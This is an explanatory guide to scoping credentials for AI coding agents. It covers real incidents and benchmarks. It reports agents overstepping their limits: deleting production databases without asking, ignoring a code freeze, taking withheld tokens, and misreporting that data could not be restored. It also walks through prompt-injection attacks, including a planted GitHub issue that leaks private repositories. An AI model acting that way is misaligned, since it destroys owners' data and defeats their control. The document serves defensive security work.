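# Which systems to connect to an AI coding agent, and which existing exposures to check first

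## What does a coding agent gain when it is given a credential?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and calls other services to complete a task. Without further access, it works on the files it has been given. Much of what a software team works with is elsewhere: bug reports in an issue tracker, error messages in a log store, customer records in a database, and the running product in a cloud account. An agent that can reach those systems can look up a failing request itself, so an engineer doesn't have to find it and paste it in.

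Each of these systems requires a credential, which is a token, key, password or login session that the system accepts as proof that a request is authorized. Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. Giving an agent a credential often takes a single line in a settings file, but the credential's scope determines much of what can later go wrong.

Many of these links now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic, which introduced the standard, reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP development kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, though downloads don't measure working connections. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories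 between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share of tools that change things rather than look them up.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks the agent to summarise the open issues on their GitHub project (the bug reports and requests people have filed).

The developer is running a program such as Claude Code, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation calls a host. The host has already shown the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some parameters. The model writes a structured call that names a tool, here `list_issues`, and fills in the parameters. The host passes the call to a connector, the software through which the agent communicates with the outside system. The connector, not the model, contacts GitHub, by attaching the credential and sending an ordinary web request. GitHub checks the token, carries out the operation and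 returns the issues, which are added to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

A GitHub request goes through if the token's scopes match those the action accepts and the token's owner has access to the repository. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* shows that the reply can list both sets of scopes. The parameters of `list_issues` are the repository and its owner, filters for state, label and date, and some settings for sorting and paging. None of them records the reason for the request, so a request made for the developer's summary can be identical to one made for someone who wants a copy of the whole tracker.

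Surapani and colleagues describe this as a gap between authentication and authorization. A valid token shows whose authority the request carries, but not whether that person meant it to be used for this operation in this task. They connect the gap to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an intermediary acts with authority that the party behind the request may not have.

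The word "server" can be confusing here. In MCP, the server is the connector, and the connected system is whatever holds the data, such as a database or an issue tracker. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) shows the two as separate boxes in its diagram and allows the server to be either a process on the developer's own machine or a remote service. A team that reports having "approved the database server" may have reviewed a few hundred lines of connector code without ever looking at the database account that the connector logs in with, although the worst that can happen depends mostly on that account.

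You also can't tell much about how access is controlled from the fact that a connector uses MCP, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Connectors reached over the web should follow the standard's authorization flow if they support authorization. Local connectors that exchange messages through a process's standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment, which is the set of values the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

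### Kinds of credential

The three properties of a credential that matter most to an owner deciding on a connection are how much it gives access to, how long it works, and whose name appears in the connected system's logs. The rows below on personal access tokens follow GitHub's rules; the details in the other rows vary by provider.

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Name in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
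| Personal access token, classic | Broad named scopes, across every repository the owner can access | Expiry optional; GitHub removes tokens after a year without use | The developer |
| Personal access token, fine-grained | Chosen permissions on chosen repositories of one owner | The creator sets it; unlimited unless the organisation caps it | The developer |
| Service-account key | Whatever roles an administrator gave the account | Often until someone replaces or deletes it | The service account, which several programs may share |
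| OAuth token | The scopes the user agreed to | From minutes to no expiry | Usually the user, sometimes with the application |
| Cloud role | The permissions policy of the role | Temporary, typically minutes to hours | The role, usually with a session name |
| Inherited login session | Everything the logged-in tool may do | Until logout, expiry or revocation | The developer |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on their account without giving it a password. The permissions on the consent screen, called scopes, are sometimes broader than the user would like. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* warns that its scopes cannot limit an application to read-only access to source code. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time.

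The inherited login session is the easiest to overlook because nobody creates it for the agent. Once a developer logs in to a command-line tool, every program running under that developer's account can use the tool. Suominen (2026), in *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI*, notes that the browser login of GitHub's command-line tool gives full access and never expires. Revoking it cuts off every machine where the developer logged in the same way, so an owner cannot use revocation to cut off only a suspect laptop.

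An agent can receive authority in two ways, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). A user can delegate it so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or an administrator can issue it to the agent's own identity. Under delegation, if a branch is deleted, the log shows the developer's name whether the developer or the agent deleted it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this as one of four recurring failures in how agents authenticate.

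GitHub recommends GitHub Apps for long-lived integrations. Each app has a separate identity, and its tokens expire after an hour. The issuer can restrict those tokens to specific repositories and permissions. A separate identity doesn't limit access by itself, though. A service account with administrator rights can still delete everything, even if the logs record its actions under its own name.

### Why the list of approved connections is too short

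Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's *effective authority* at a given time as the set of operation–resource pairs that it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. "Push code to repository A" and "read the issues of repository B" are two such pairs. The set includes every operation the agent can cause, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

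Suppose an agent's only approved connection is to the issue tracker, but it runs on a developer's laptop, under the developer's account, and can execute commands because it has to run tests. Unless something confines it, it can also read the developer's files, inspect environment variables, and start any command-line tool that is already logged in. Ganesan lists SSH keys (which open remote machines and code repositories), GitHub tokens, cloud command-line profiles, and publishing tokens for package registries among the credentials that agents typically inherit this way. These are ambient credentials, which the agent can read or use even though nobody gave them to it for its task. The programs that the agent starts inherit the same access, and the agent's own safeguards may not monitor what those programs do.

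Even the approved connector can leave a credential where the agent can read it. GitHub (2026) advises users of its MCP server to keep the token in an environment variable or a local settings file, and adds that some applications require the token itself in their configuration. An agent with a command line may well be able to read it in any of these places, which limits the protection that restrictions at the connector can provide. GitHub (2026) also describes a read-only mode, in which the connector offers only tools that read, and GitHub (2025) describes enabling individual tools by name. Both settings reduce the number of tools offered to the model, but they do not change the token's permissions. If its scope includes writing, any program that sends the token straight to GitHub can still write.

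Long-lived tokens of this kind are common in open-source MCP servers. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 such servers, of which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. He also cites a separate survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid. That survey covers only published files, so it doesn't measure how many tokens are in private folders, where an agent would find them.

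A complete inventory of an agent's access may not be possible. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme in which a central issuer grants and withdraws an agent's authority, but they concede that the issuer can measure only what it has issued, which excludes both credentials inside tools and the tokens that connectors retain. They treat sound accounting for authority as an open research question, so an owner should read any list of an agent's access as a minimum.

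### One GitHub token, several tasks

The usual remedy for excess access is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues use the GitHub connector to show that ordinary practice is far from this rule, and why the rule is harder to follow with agents than it sounds.

If the developer gives the connector a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope, the agent can use most of the connector's default tools in every repository the developer can access. The tool list GitHub published in June 2026 has 41 tools in the default configuration, and all but two work without a further scope for organisation data. Sixteen can write, including tools for pushing code, deleting files and merging proposed changes. Summarising one repository's issues takes only two read-only tools, `list_issues` and `issue_read`.

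The token gives access to more than the count of tools suggests. Other groups of tools are off by default but accept the same scope. They include one that starts automated build jobs and one that lists secret-scanning alerts, which are GitHub's reports of keys and passwords found in code. Someone can turn these groups on in a configuration file without issuing a new token.

A fine-grained token fits the summary far better. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that the developer can limit the token to one repository and to chosen permissions, in this case reading issues, and that an organisation can require approval before it works. Every fine-grained token can still read all public repositories on GitHub.

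A reviewer has to look at the token's permissions, because the agent's list of tools can be misleading. GitHub (2026) reports that its connector hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, but shows every tool to the holder of a fine-grained token and relies on GitHub's interface to refuse calls the token doesn't permit. An agent with a narrower token may therefore list more tools.

The developer next asks the agent to fix a failing build. The agent needs to read the code, change it and propose the change, but the read-only token for issues permits none of that. The task after that may involve another repository. Each time, the developer must edit the token, create another, or settle for one broad enough to cover every task.

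According to GitHub, a fine-grained token also cannot be used to contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member, work across several organisations at once, or call the Checks interface. The connector's tool for reading proposed changes has an option that needs this interface to fetch check runs, the individual automated jobs that pass or fail on a change. A developer with a broken build therefore has a reason to choose the classic token.

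A token with broad permissions is riskier because agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents did this in over 30% of cases. Unneeded permissions can lead to damage even without an attack, as when an agent deleted production data at the software company PocketOS.

An attacker can also misuse the agent's credential, most often through prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Coding agents read many things that strangers can write, including issues, the titles of proposed changes, README files and the source code of other people's packages. The model receives this material as text alongside the developer's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Surapani and colleagues describe the effect as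 borrowed authority. The attacker has no credential but acts through the agent's, so the connected system receives a valid token and a request for a permitted operation. In a demonstration on GitHub, an issue in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones. Parkinson and colleagues say a read-only token limited to the public repository would have prevented this.

The owner of an internal system therefore has three decisions to make. The first is whether the agent should have the connection at all, given its benefits to the work and its risks. If so, the second is which credential to issue, with what scope and lifetime, and under whose name. The third is which of the agent's existing access to check, and in what order. The third can't wait for the other two, because the agent can already reach the keys in the developer's files and the logged-in tools, whether or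 not anyone approves a connector.

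## What happens when an agent makes a mistake with a live credential?

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes car-rental booking software, found a key of this kind and used it to delete the company's production database. The founder published a long account the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own soon afterwards. The founder and Railway disagree about who was at fault but agree on most of what happened, so the case shows fairly clearly how large a loss one credential can allow.

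### The token at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where a team tests changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk where a service keeps its data.

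To delete a volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domain names, and he writes that he didn't know it could do anything else. Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and the production volume was deleted nine seconds later.

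Accounts differ on the date. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* shows that Crane's post is dated 25 April 2026, but Crane says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups because, Crane writes, Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable.

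Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the deleted database and the customer has all its data back. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own. The API request had also triggered further deletions in Railway's records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

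Before granting a credential, an owner needs to estimate its worst credible loss, meaning the largest loss it could realistically cause after subtracting what can be restored. On that Friday, Crane would have had to estimate a loss of three months of his customers' bookings, because he didn't know about any later copy. The actual loss was much smaller, but he couldn't have counted on that. It seems safest to let a backup reduce the estimate only if someone has restored from it.

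### Would a narrower token have helped?

Crane argues that every Railway token is effectively an admin token, because it isn't limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has four levels of access and that this token had the broadest.

| Level | What it opens | Would it have covered the deleted volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account, in every workspace the user belongs to | Yes; PocketOS's token was of this kind |
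| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if issued for the workspace with the production database |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it | Only if issued for production |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has granted to a third-party application | Only if the user had granted it |

Railway seems to be right about environments, because a project token limited to staging could not have accessed the production volume. Crane's complaint about operations is harder to dismiss, because Abdelwahab describes the account, workspace and project levels by where a token works and mentions no limit on what it can do there. Crane needed a token that could only change domain names, presumably for the live service. A project token for production might have let him do that, but it might also have let the agent delete the production volume.

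Checking what else the token could do before saving it to disk would have prevented the loss. But Crane says that Railway gave no warning when he created the token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right level of access obvious and that the easiest route gave too much. A recent backup outside Railway would have limited the loss whatever the token permitted.

Railway's API used to delete volumes immediately, but it now keeps them recoverable for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Railway also delays deleting the backups. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane did, but a team that lost a little-used volume on a Friday evening would have only until Sunday evening to recover it, possibly before anyone was back at work.

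The agent also had written safety rules, some from Crane in the project's configuration and some from Cursor. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises some caution, since part of the story is the chatbot's own report. A model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation, which may not describe what caused the action. The API request is better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab print the same one.

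Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP connector, which keeps no token on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. He thinks this means an agent can't "go rogue", but that claim is too strong. The PocketOS agent didn't go through a connector, and even if it had, the old token would still have been in the file.

### Two earlier cases

An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 also led to a dispute. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* says that, according to the newspaper, the incident affected a service in parts of mainland China and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes,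 but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon responded in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The company blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, and only in one of 39 regions. It added that no customer contacted the company about the interruption, and called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

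These accounts are closer than they sound. Amazon doesn't deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's version includes the excessive permissions. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether to call Kiro's action or the excessive permissions the cause, when both were necessary. A script or a tired engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but the role did no damage until something used it in this way.

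We don't think the owner of a system has to settle that argument. Before the incident, the owner could have checked the role's permissions but not Kiro's choice. Comparing what the role allowed with what the engineer needed would have exposed the problem. Amazon's own remedy supports this view, since the one new safeguard it names is mandatory peer review for production access.

An older case involves Replit, whose agent builds and hosts applications. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor trying out the agent, reported that it had deleted his application's production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. If that separation had been in place and the agent had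 held a credential for only the development database, the live records could have stayed intact even when it ignored the freeze.

Most mistakes are less dramatic, and the companies involved rarely publish them. Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from an internal log. One agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

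### How often do agents take more access than they need?

We can't calculate a rate from a handful of incidents, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without damage, but a benchmark lets us measure one, at least under artificial conditions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, the test mentioned earlier, in which 6 of 11 agents often chose a more powerful tool than the job needed.

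Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools with limited permissions, and three are more powerful. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the normal personnel system, or it can write directly to the employee database and skip that system's checks and notifications. Yang and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the agent used a powerful tool because it had to. They confirmed that the ordinary tools were sufficient by having two models judge each one and then having people review the scenarios.

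The agent gets five turns, and the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

Errors had a large effect on tool choice. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios. It chose the powerful tool first in only 5 of them, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Infrastructure tasks, such as finding out why a service won't start, had some of the highest rates of over-privileged choices, possibly because administrator tools look like a reasonable response to a fault.

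Ordinary safety training did not fix this in the two small models that Yang and colleagues tested. After they trained the models to refuse harmful requests, both became much better at refusing, but on ToolPrivBench one improved only from 68.8% to 62.5% and the other got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the scenarios contain no harmful requests. The agent is doing what the user asked, with tools it is allowed to use.

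### Does it help to label the powerful tools?

Perhaps the agents don't know which tools are powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by running all 544 scenarios on eight models. The study compared five conditions: no extra information, an instruction to use the least privilege, a label on each tool showing its privilege, that label and the instruction together, and an irrelevant label showing the tool's typical response time. With some additional controls, this came to 27,456 runs.

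The privilege label said whether a tool could read, write or administer, and rated its power from 1 to 10. The first call to each ordinary tool failed and a second call always succeeded, so an agent never needed a powerful tool if it was willing to try again. The largest improvements among the hosted models came from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

| Condition, Qwen3.5-397B | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
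|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Labels alone cut over-privileged choices by 19.3 percentage points, the largest drop they produced on any model. But the middle column shows that with labels, the agent usually tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors, and then used a powerful one anyway, so Parkinson and colleagues describe the labels' effect as mostly a delay. Adding the instruction to retry at the same level first raised safe completion to 51.1%. Only GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-8B did better with labels and the instruction together, and both started above 50%. Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios where it didn't need one.

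GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with the combination. Claude rarely took a powerful tool in any condition, but with no extra information it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the failures. The scoring treats that as an unfinished task, though the owner of a production database would probably want the agent to stop there.

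Parkinson and colleagues also tested three small models in runs without any errors. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, chose an over-privileged tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With errors, those rates rose to 56.6% and 63.4%. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't react to errors in this way. If the Qwen result carries over to real work, a trial that runs smoothly will make an agent look safer than it is, and an owner would learn more by watching what the agent does when a login fails.

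These percentages don't measure the chance of an accident, because the tools are simulated, the errors follow a script, and the labels separate ordinary from powerful tools perfectly, which real labels wouldn't. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once, with one order of tools. Neither study includes the newest frontier models, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The scenarios also don't cover what happened at PocketOS, since the agent has permission to use all six tools.

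### Credentials the agent was not given

The best evidence on agents that go looking for a credential comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with each major model. These reports describe tests and internal use, but they mostly don't give rates that an owner could apply to their own systems.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, describes tests in which the intended solution to a task was impossible but an improper shortcut was available. In some versions, the shortcut was to take credentials and get past a login without asking the user. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the most blatant shortcuts, but it often found other workarounds that the user probably didn't intend. Unlike earlier models, it did so even when its instructions discouraged this. The model operated a computer through its screen in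 these tests, so they are only a rough guide to coding work.

The American Bazaar's summary of the same card reports two cases closer to coding work. In one, the model used a GitHub token that wasn't its own. In the other, it used a Slack token from its environment to interact with systems it wasn't supposed to access. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

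The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports more serious behaviour in early versions. According to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, these versions searched for credentials and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had withheld, including those for messaging and source control. A more capable model can find credentials that a weaker one would miss, so a key that an older agent never found isn't necessarily safe.

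Newer models may also behave better. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, but it also reports less favorable results from outside evaluations of Astra. We would take the improvement seriously but wouldn't give a credential broader access because of it.

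### Would the user have stopped it?

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command, but users may approve these prompts too readily for them to be the main safeguard. The widely repeated figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of them comes from Anthropic's post on auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. To test whether people would reject a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

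The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with a production system, so people may do better at work. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, its replacement for these prompts, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. In Anthropic's earlier post, it had missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

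Agents often run commands without showing an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that nearly half of active command-line users have created standing rules that approve some commands in advance. A database's owner usually doesn't control these settings, because they belong to whoever runs the agent.

Even a careful reader can only judge what the prompt shows. The PocketOS request was to delete a volume identified by a string of characters, and it did not include the word "production". A developer who believed the agent was working in staging might well have approved it.

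### Judge the credential by what it permits

One could object that companies often trust engineers with credentials that could destroy the business, so if an agent behaves at least as well as an engineer, its credential shouldn't be held to a stricter standard.

An engineer's past record is some guide to how they will act next month, but an agent's may not be, since the model behind it can change while the token stays the same. The measured rates also vary too much between models to apply one model's rate to another. On ToolPrivBench, they range from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B.

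Even the low figure isn't very reassuring if the choice comes up often. If an agent faced one such choice every working day, with an independent 2.6% chance of taking the more powerful tool each time, the chance that it would do so at least once in 100 days would be 1 − 0.974<sup>100</sup>, or about 93%. That isn't the chance of a disaster, because real work contains fewer scripted errors and most over-privileged choices do no damage. But you can't judge from an agent's good average behaviour how bad its worst day will be.

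A credential's permissions are more stable than the model's behavior, and an owner can check them before anything goes wrong. They also limit the damage from attacks. Someone who steals the token or injects an instruction can do whatever the token allows, however well the model behaves on its own.

We think an owner should use the credential's permissions to work out the worst credible loss, and the agent's expected behaviour only to judge how likely that loss is. A good record is reason enough to connect an agent that can at worst mislabel some issues, a mistake someone can fix in an hour. But if the agent can delete the only copy of the customer database, the owner should narrow the credential or protect the data first, however good the agent's record is.

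## When does a harmless-looking connection let data leak?

A credential's permissions show an owner what one connection allows. But an agent often has several connections, and two that are safe separately can together let an attacker steal data. For example, an agent that only reads public bug reports has no secrets to reveal, and one that searches the company's private code is fairly safe if no outsider can influence it. If one agent does both and can also post replies, a stranger can ask for the code in a bug report, and the agent may post it.

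An attacker can leak data by chaining tools that are harmless individually, without breaking any of the connections. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) include such attacks in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use MCP. They kept a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in production. The owner of a log store therefore has to consider what else the agent can reach before approving a connection.

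### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Three properties are dangerous together: the agent reads text that outsiders can write, it has access to private data, and it can send data out or change something. The software developer Simon Willison named an early version of this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). His version covers data theft, so its third property is only the ability to communicate externally.

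Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as external communication, even one that only loads an image, along with any link the agent shows to the user. An agent with no permission to post anything can still leak a password if it displays an image whose web address contains the password, because loading the image sends that address to whoever runs the site. Software vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route the data took. They can't do this for a set of connectors that a user has assembled, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

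Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similarly named policy from the Chromium browser project. The rule limits an agent to two of the three properties per session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

Meta's properties are broader than Willison's because they include access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and changes to a system as well as external communication. Suppose an agent reads public issues and can replace the running version of a product, but cannot see customer data or send anything out. Willison's test doesn't flag this agent, because it has no private data to leak. Meta's rule does, because a planted issue could lead the agent to take the product down. We think Meta's rule is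 the better guide for an owner deciding whether to grant write access.

Willison tells users to avoid the combination, while Meta allows it under supervision. Meta's rule is easier to follow, but its protection depends on how well the supervision works.

### Why revoking a credential can come too late

Revoking a credential stops new requests, but the results of earlier ones stay in the agent's context, the text the model receives at each step. If an agent has read a customer's record, it can still post that record after someone revokes its database access. Planted instructions persist in the same way. An agent that reads a hostile issue may act on it an hour later, when a developer gives it a deployment key for an unrelated job.

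Parkinson and colleagues therefore attach the properties to the session. In their proposed scheme, a session keeps the properties of every permission the agent has held since the session began, and it ends only when the system discards the agent's context. Any sub-agents inherit these properties. The researchers illustrate this with a short simulation, using numbers they chose for the purpose. An injected agent gains read access to private repositories and asks to open a pull request (a proposed change) on a public one, but the system refuses. The agent later loses all access to private code. When it asks again about 15 minutes after that, the system still refuses because the private code may still be in the context.

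Meta allows an agent to use the internet and then switch to internal systems within a session, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it switches. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme would block this, because the earlier internet access still counts against the session. Meta's order seems sound to us for preventing leaks, because a channel that closes before the private data arrives can't carry that data out, unless the agent has left something running that can.

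Starting a new session helps only if it doesn't load the same material again. If the agent saved a private file or a planted instruction to its notes, a new session that reads those notes has the same problem. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme relies on memory and caches being cleared when the session ends, and it can't track data that the agent has passed to someone else.

### Eight common systems

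*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists places where an outsider can plant text for an agent to read: support tickets, emails, calendar events, issue trackers, pull requests and shared documents. The table below covers all three properties for eight systems in a typical setup. Its last column assumes a credential with write access.

| System | Text from outsiders | Private data | Way to send data out or change something |
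|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue tracker | Yes, anyone can file an issue | Usually little | Yes, comments are public |
| Support inbox | Yes | Yes, customers' details | Yes, replies go to customers |
| Log store | Often, in recorded requests and errors | Usually | Rarely |
| Internal wiki | Sometimes, when staff paste it in | Yes | Edits, which mostly only staff can see |
| Customer database | Yes, in any field customers fill in | Yes | Yes, including fields that customers can see |
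| Chat | Yes, if it has guests or relays outside messages | Yes | Yes |
| Package registry | Yes, in descriptions and code | Only if it holds private packages | Yes, by publishing a package |
| Deployment account | Sometimes, in build output | Yes, often including other credentials | Yes, it changes the live product |

A support inbox or a customer database can have all three properties on its own. A read-only credential usually changes the last column to "no" for that connection, but the session may still be able to send data out another way. A coding agent with a command line and open internet access can send data anywhere, even if every connector is read-only.

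### A log connection that becomes unsafe

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to find out why some payments fail. The team gives it a read-only credential for the log store and runs it in an environment that can reach only the logs and the model. The logs contain customers' email addresses and order numbers.

They also contain text from outsiders. A web server normally records the address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can set both to almost anything. Applications often also log search terms, rejected form entries and the names of uploaded files. The session therefore has two of the properties from the start. A planted line could mislead the agent about the cause of the failures, but the agent has nowhere to send the email addresses. We think this connection is acceptable as long as the window showing the agent's answers doesn't load images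 from the web.

A few months later, someone in customer support asks to have the same agent read and answer tickets. An attacker can then open a ticket and claim that support needs other customers' log entries to solve the problem. If the agent complies, it searches the logs and includes the entries in its reply. Both credentials permit all of these requests. Errico and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which an agent reads a ticket containing instructions to collect logs and upload them to an outside address.

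The log credential is still read-only, and its owner may not know about the tickets. Adding only the tickets would have made it easier to plant text, but the agent would still have had no way to send the logs out. Adding only the replies would have been enough to make a leak possible, because the logs already contained text from outsiders. An attacker would then have had to guess which log entries the agent would read, which is harder than opening a ticket but possible.

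The log store's owner could have approved the connection only for sessions that can't post externally. The agent can then draft a reply for a support worker to send, though the worker has to check it for other people's data. An approval for just "read-only access to logs" doesn't rule out giving the agent the ability to post externally later.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The researchers planted an issue containing malicious instructions in the public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the test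 user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching, so the agent can make the whole chain of tool calls after one ordinary request.

The connector's code worked as intended, and Invariant Labs argues that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the connector. The company recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session and monitoring it continuously, and it offers tools for both. The one-repository limit would have stopped this attack because the session with the planted issue could not have opened any private code. It would also hinder a developer whose change spans two repositories.

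GitHub has since made several changes to the connector that address parts of Invariant Labs' demonstration, though its announcements don't mention it. In August 2025 GitHub began scanning calls to public repositories through the remote version of the connector and blocking those that contain a detectable secret, such as a password or token. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan probably wouldn't have caught the data in the demonstration, because a salary isn't that kind of secret.

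In December 2025 GitHub announced that the connector removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This makes it harder to plant instructions that a person reading the page would miss, but visible instructions still get through. GitHub also introduced lockdown mode, an optional setting for public repositories that withholds content written by anyone without push access (the right to change the repository's code).

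Lockdown mode deals with the cause more directly, because it keeps the planted issue from reaching the model. But for a popular open-source project, most of the useful bug reports may come from people without push access, so a maintainer who turns on lockdown mode and asks for a summary of the issues could miss those reports.

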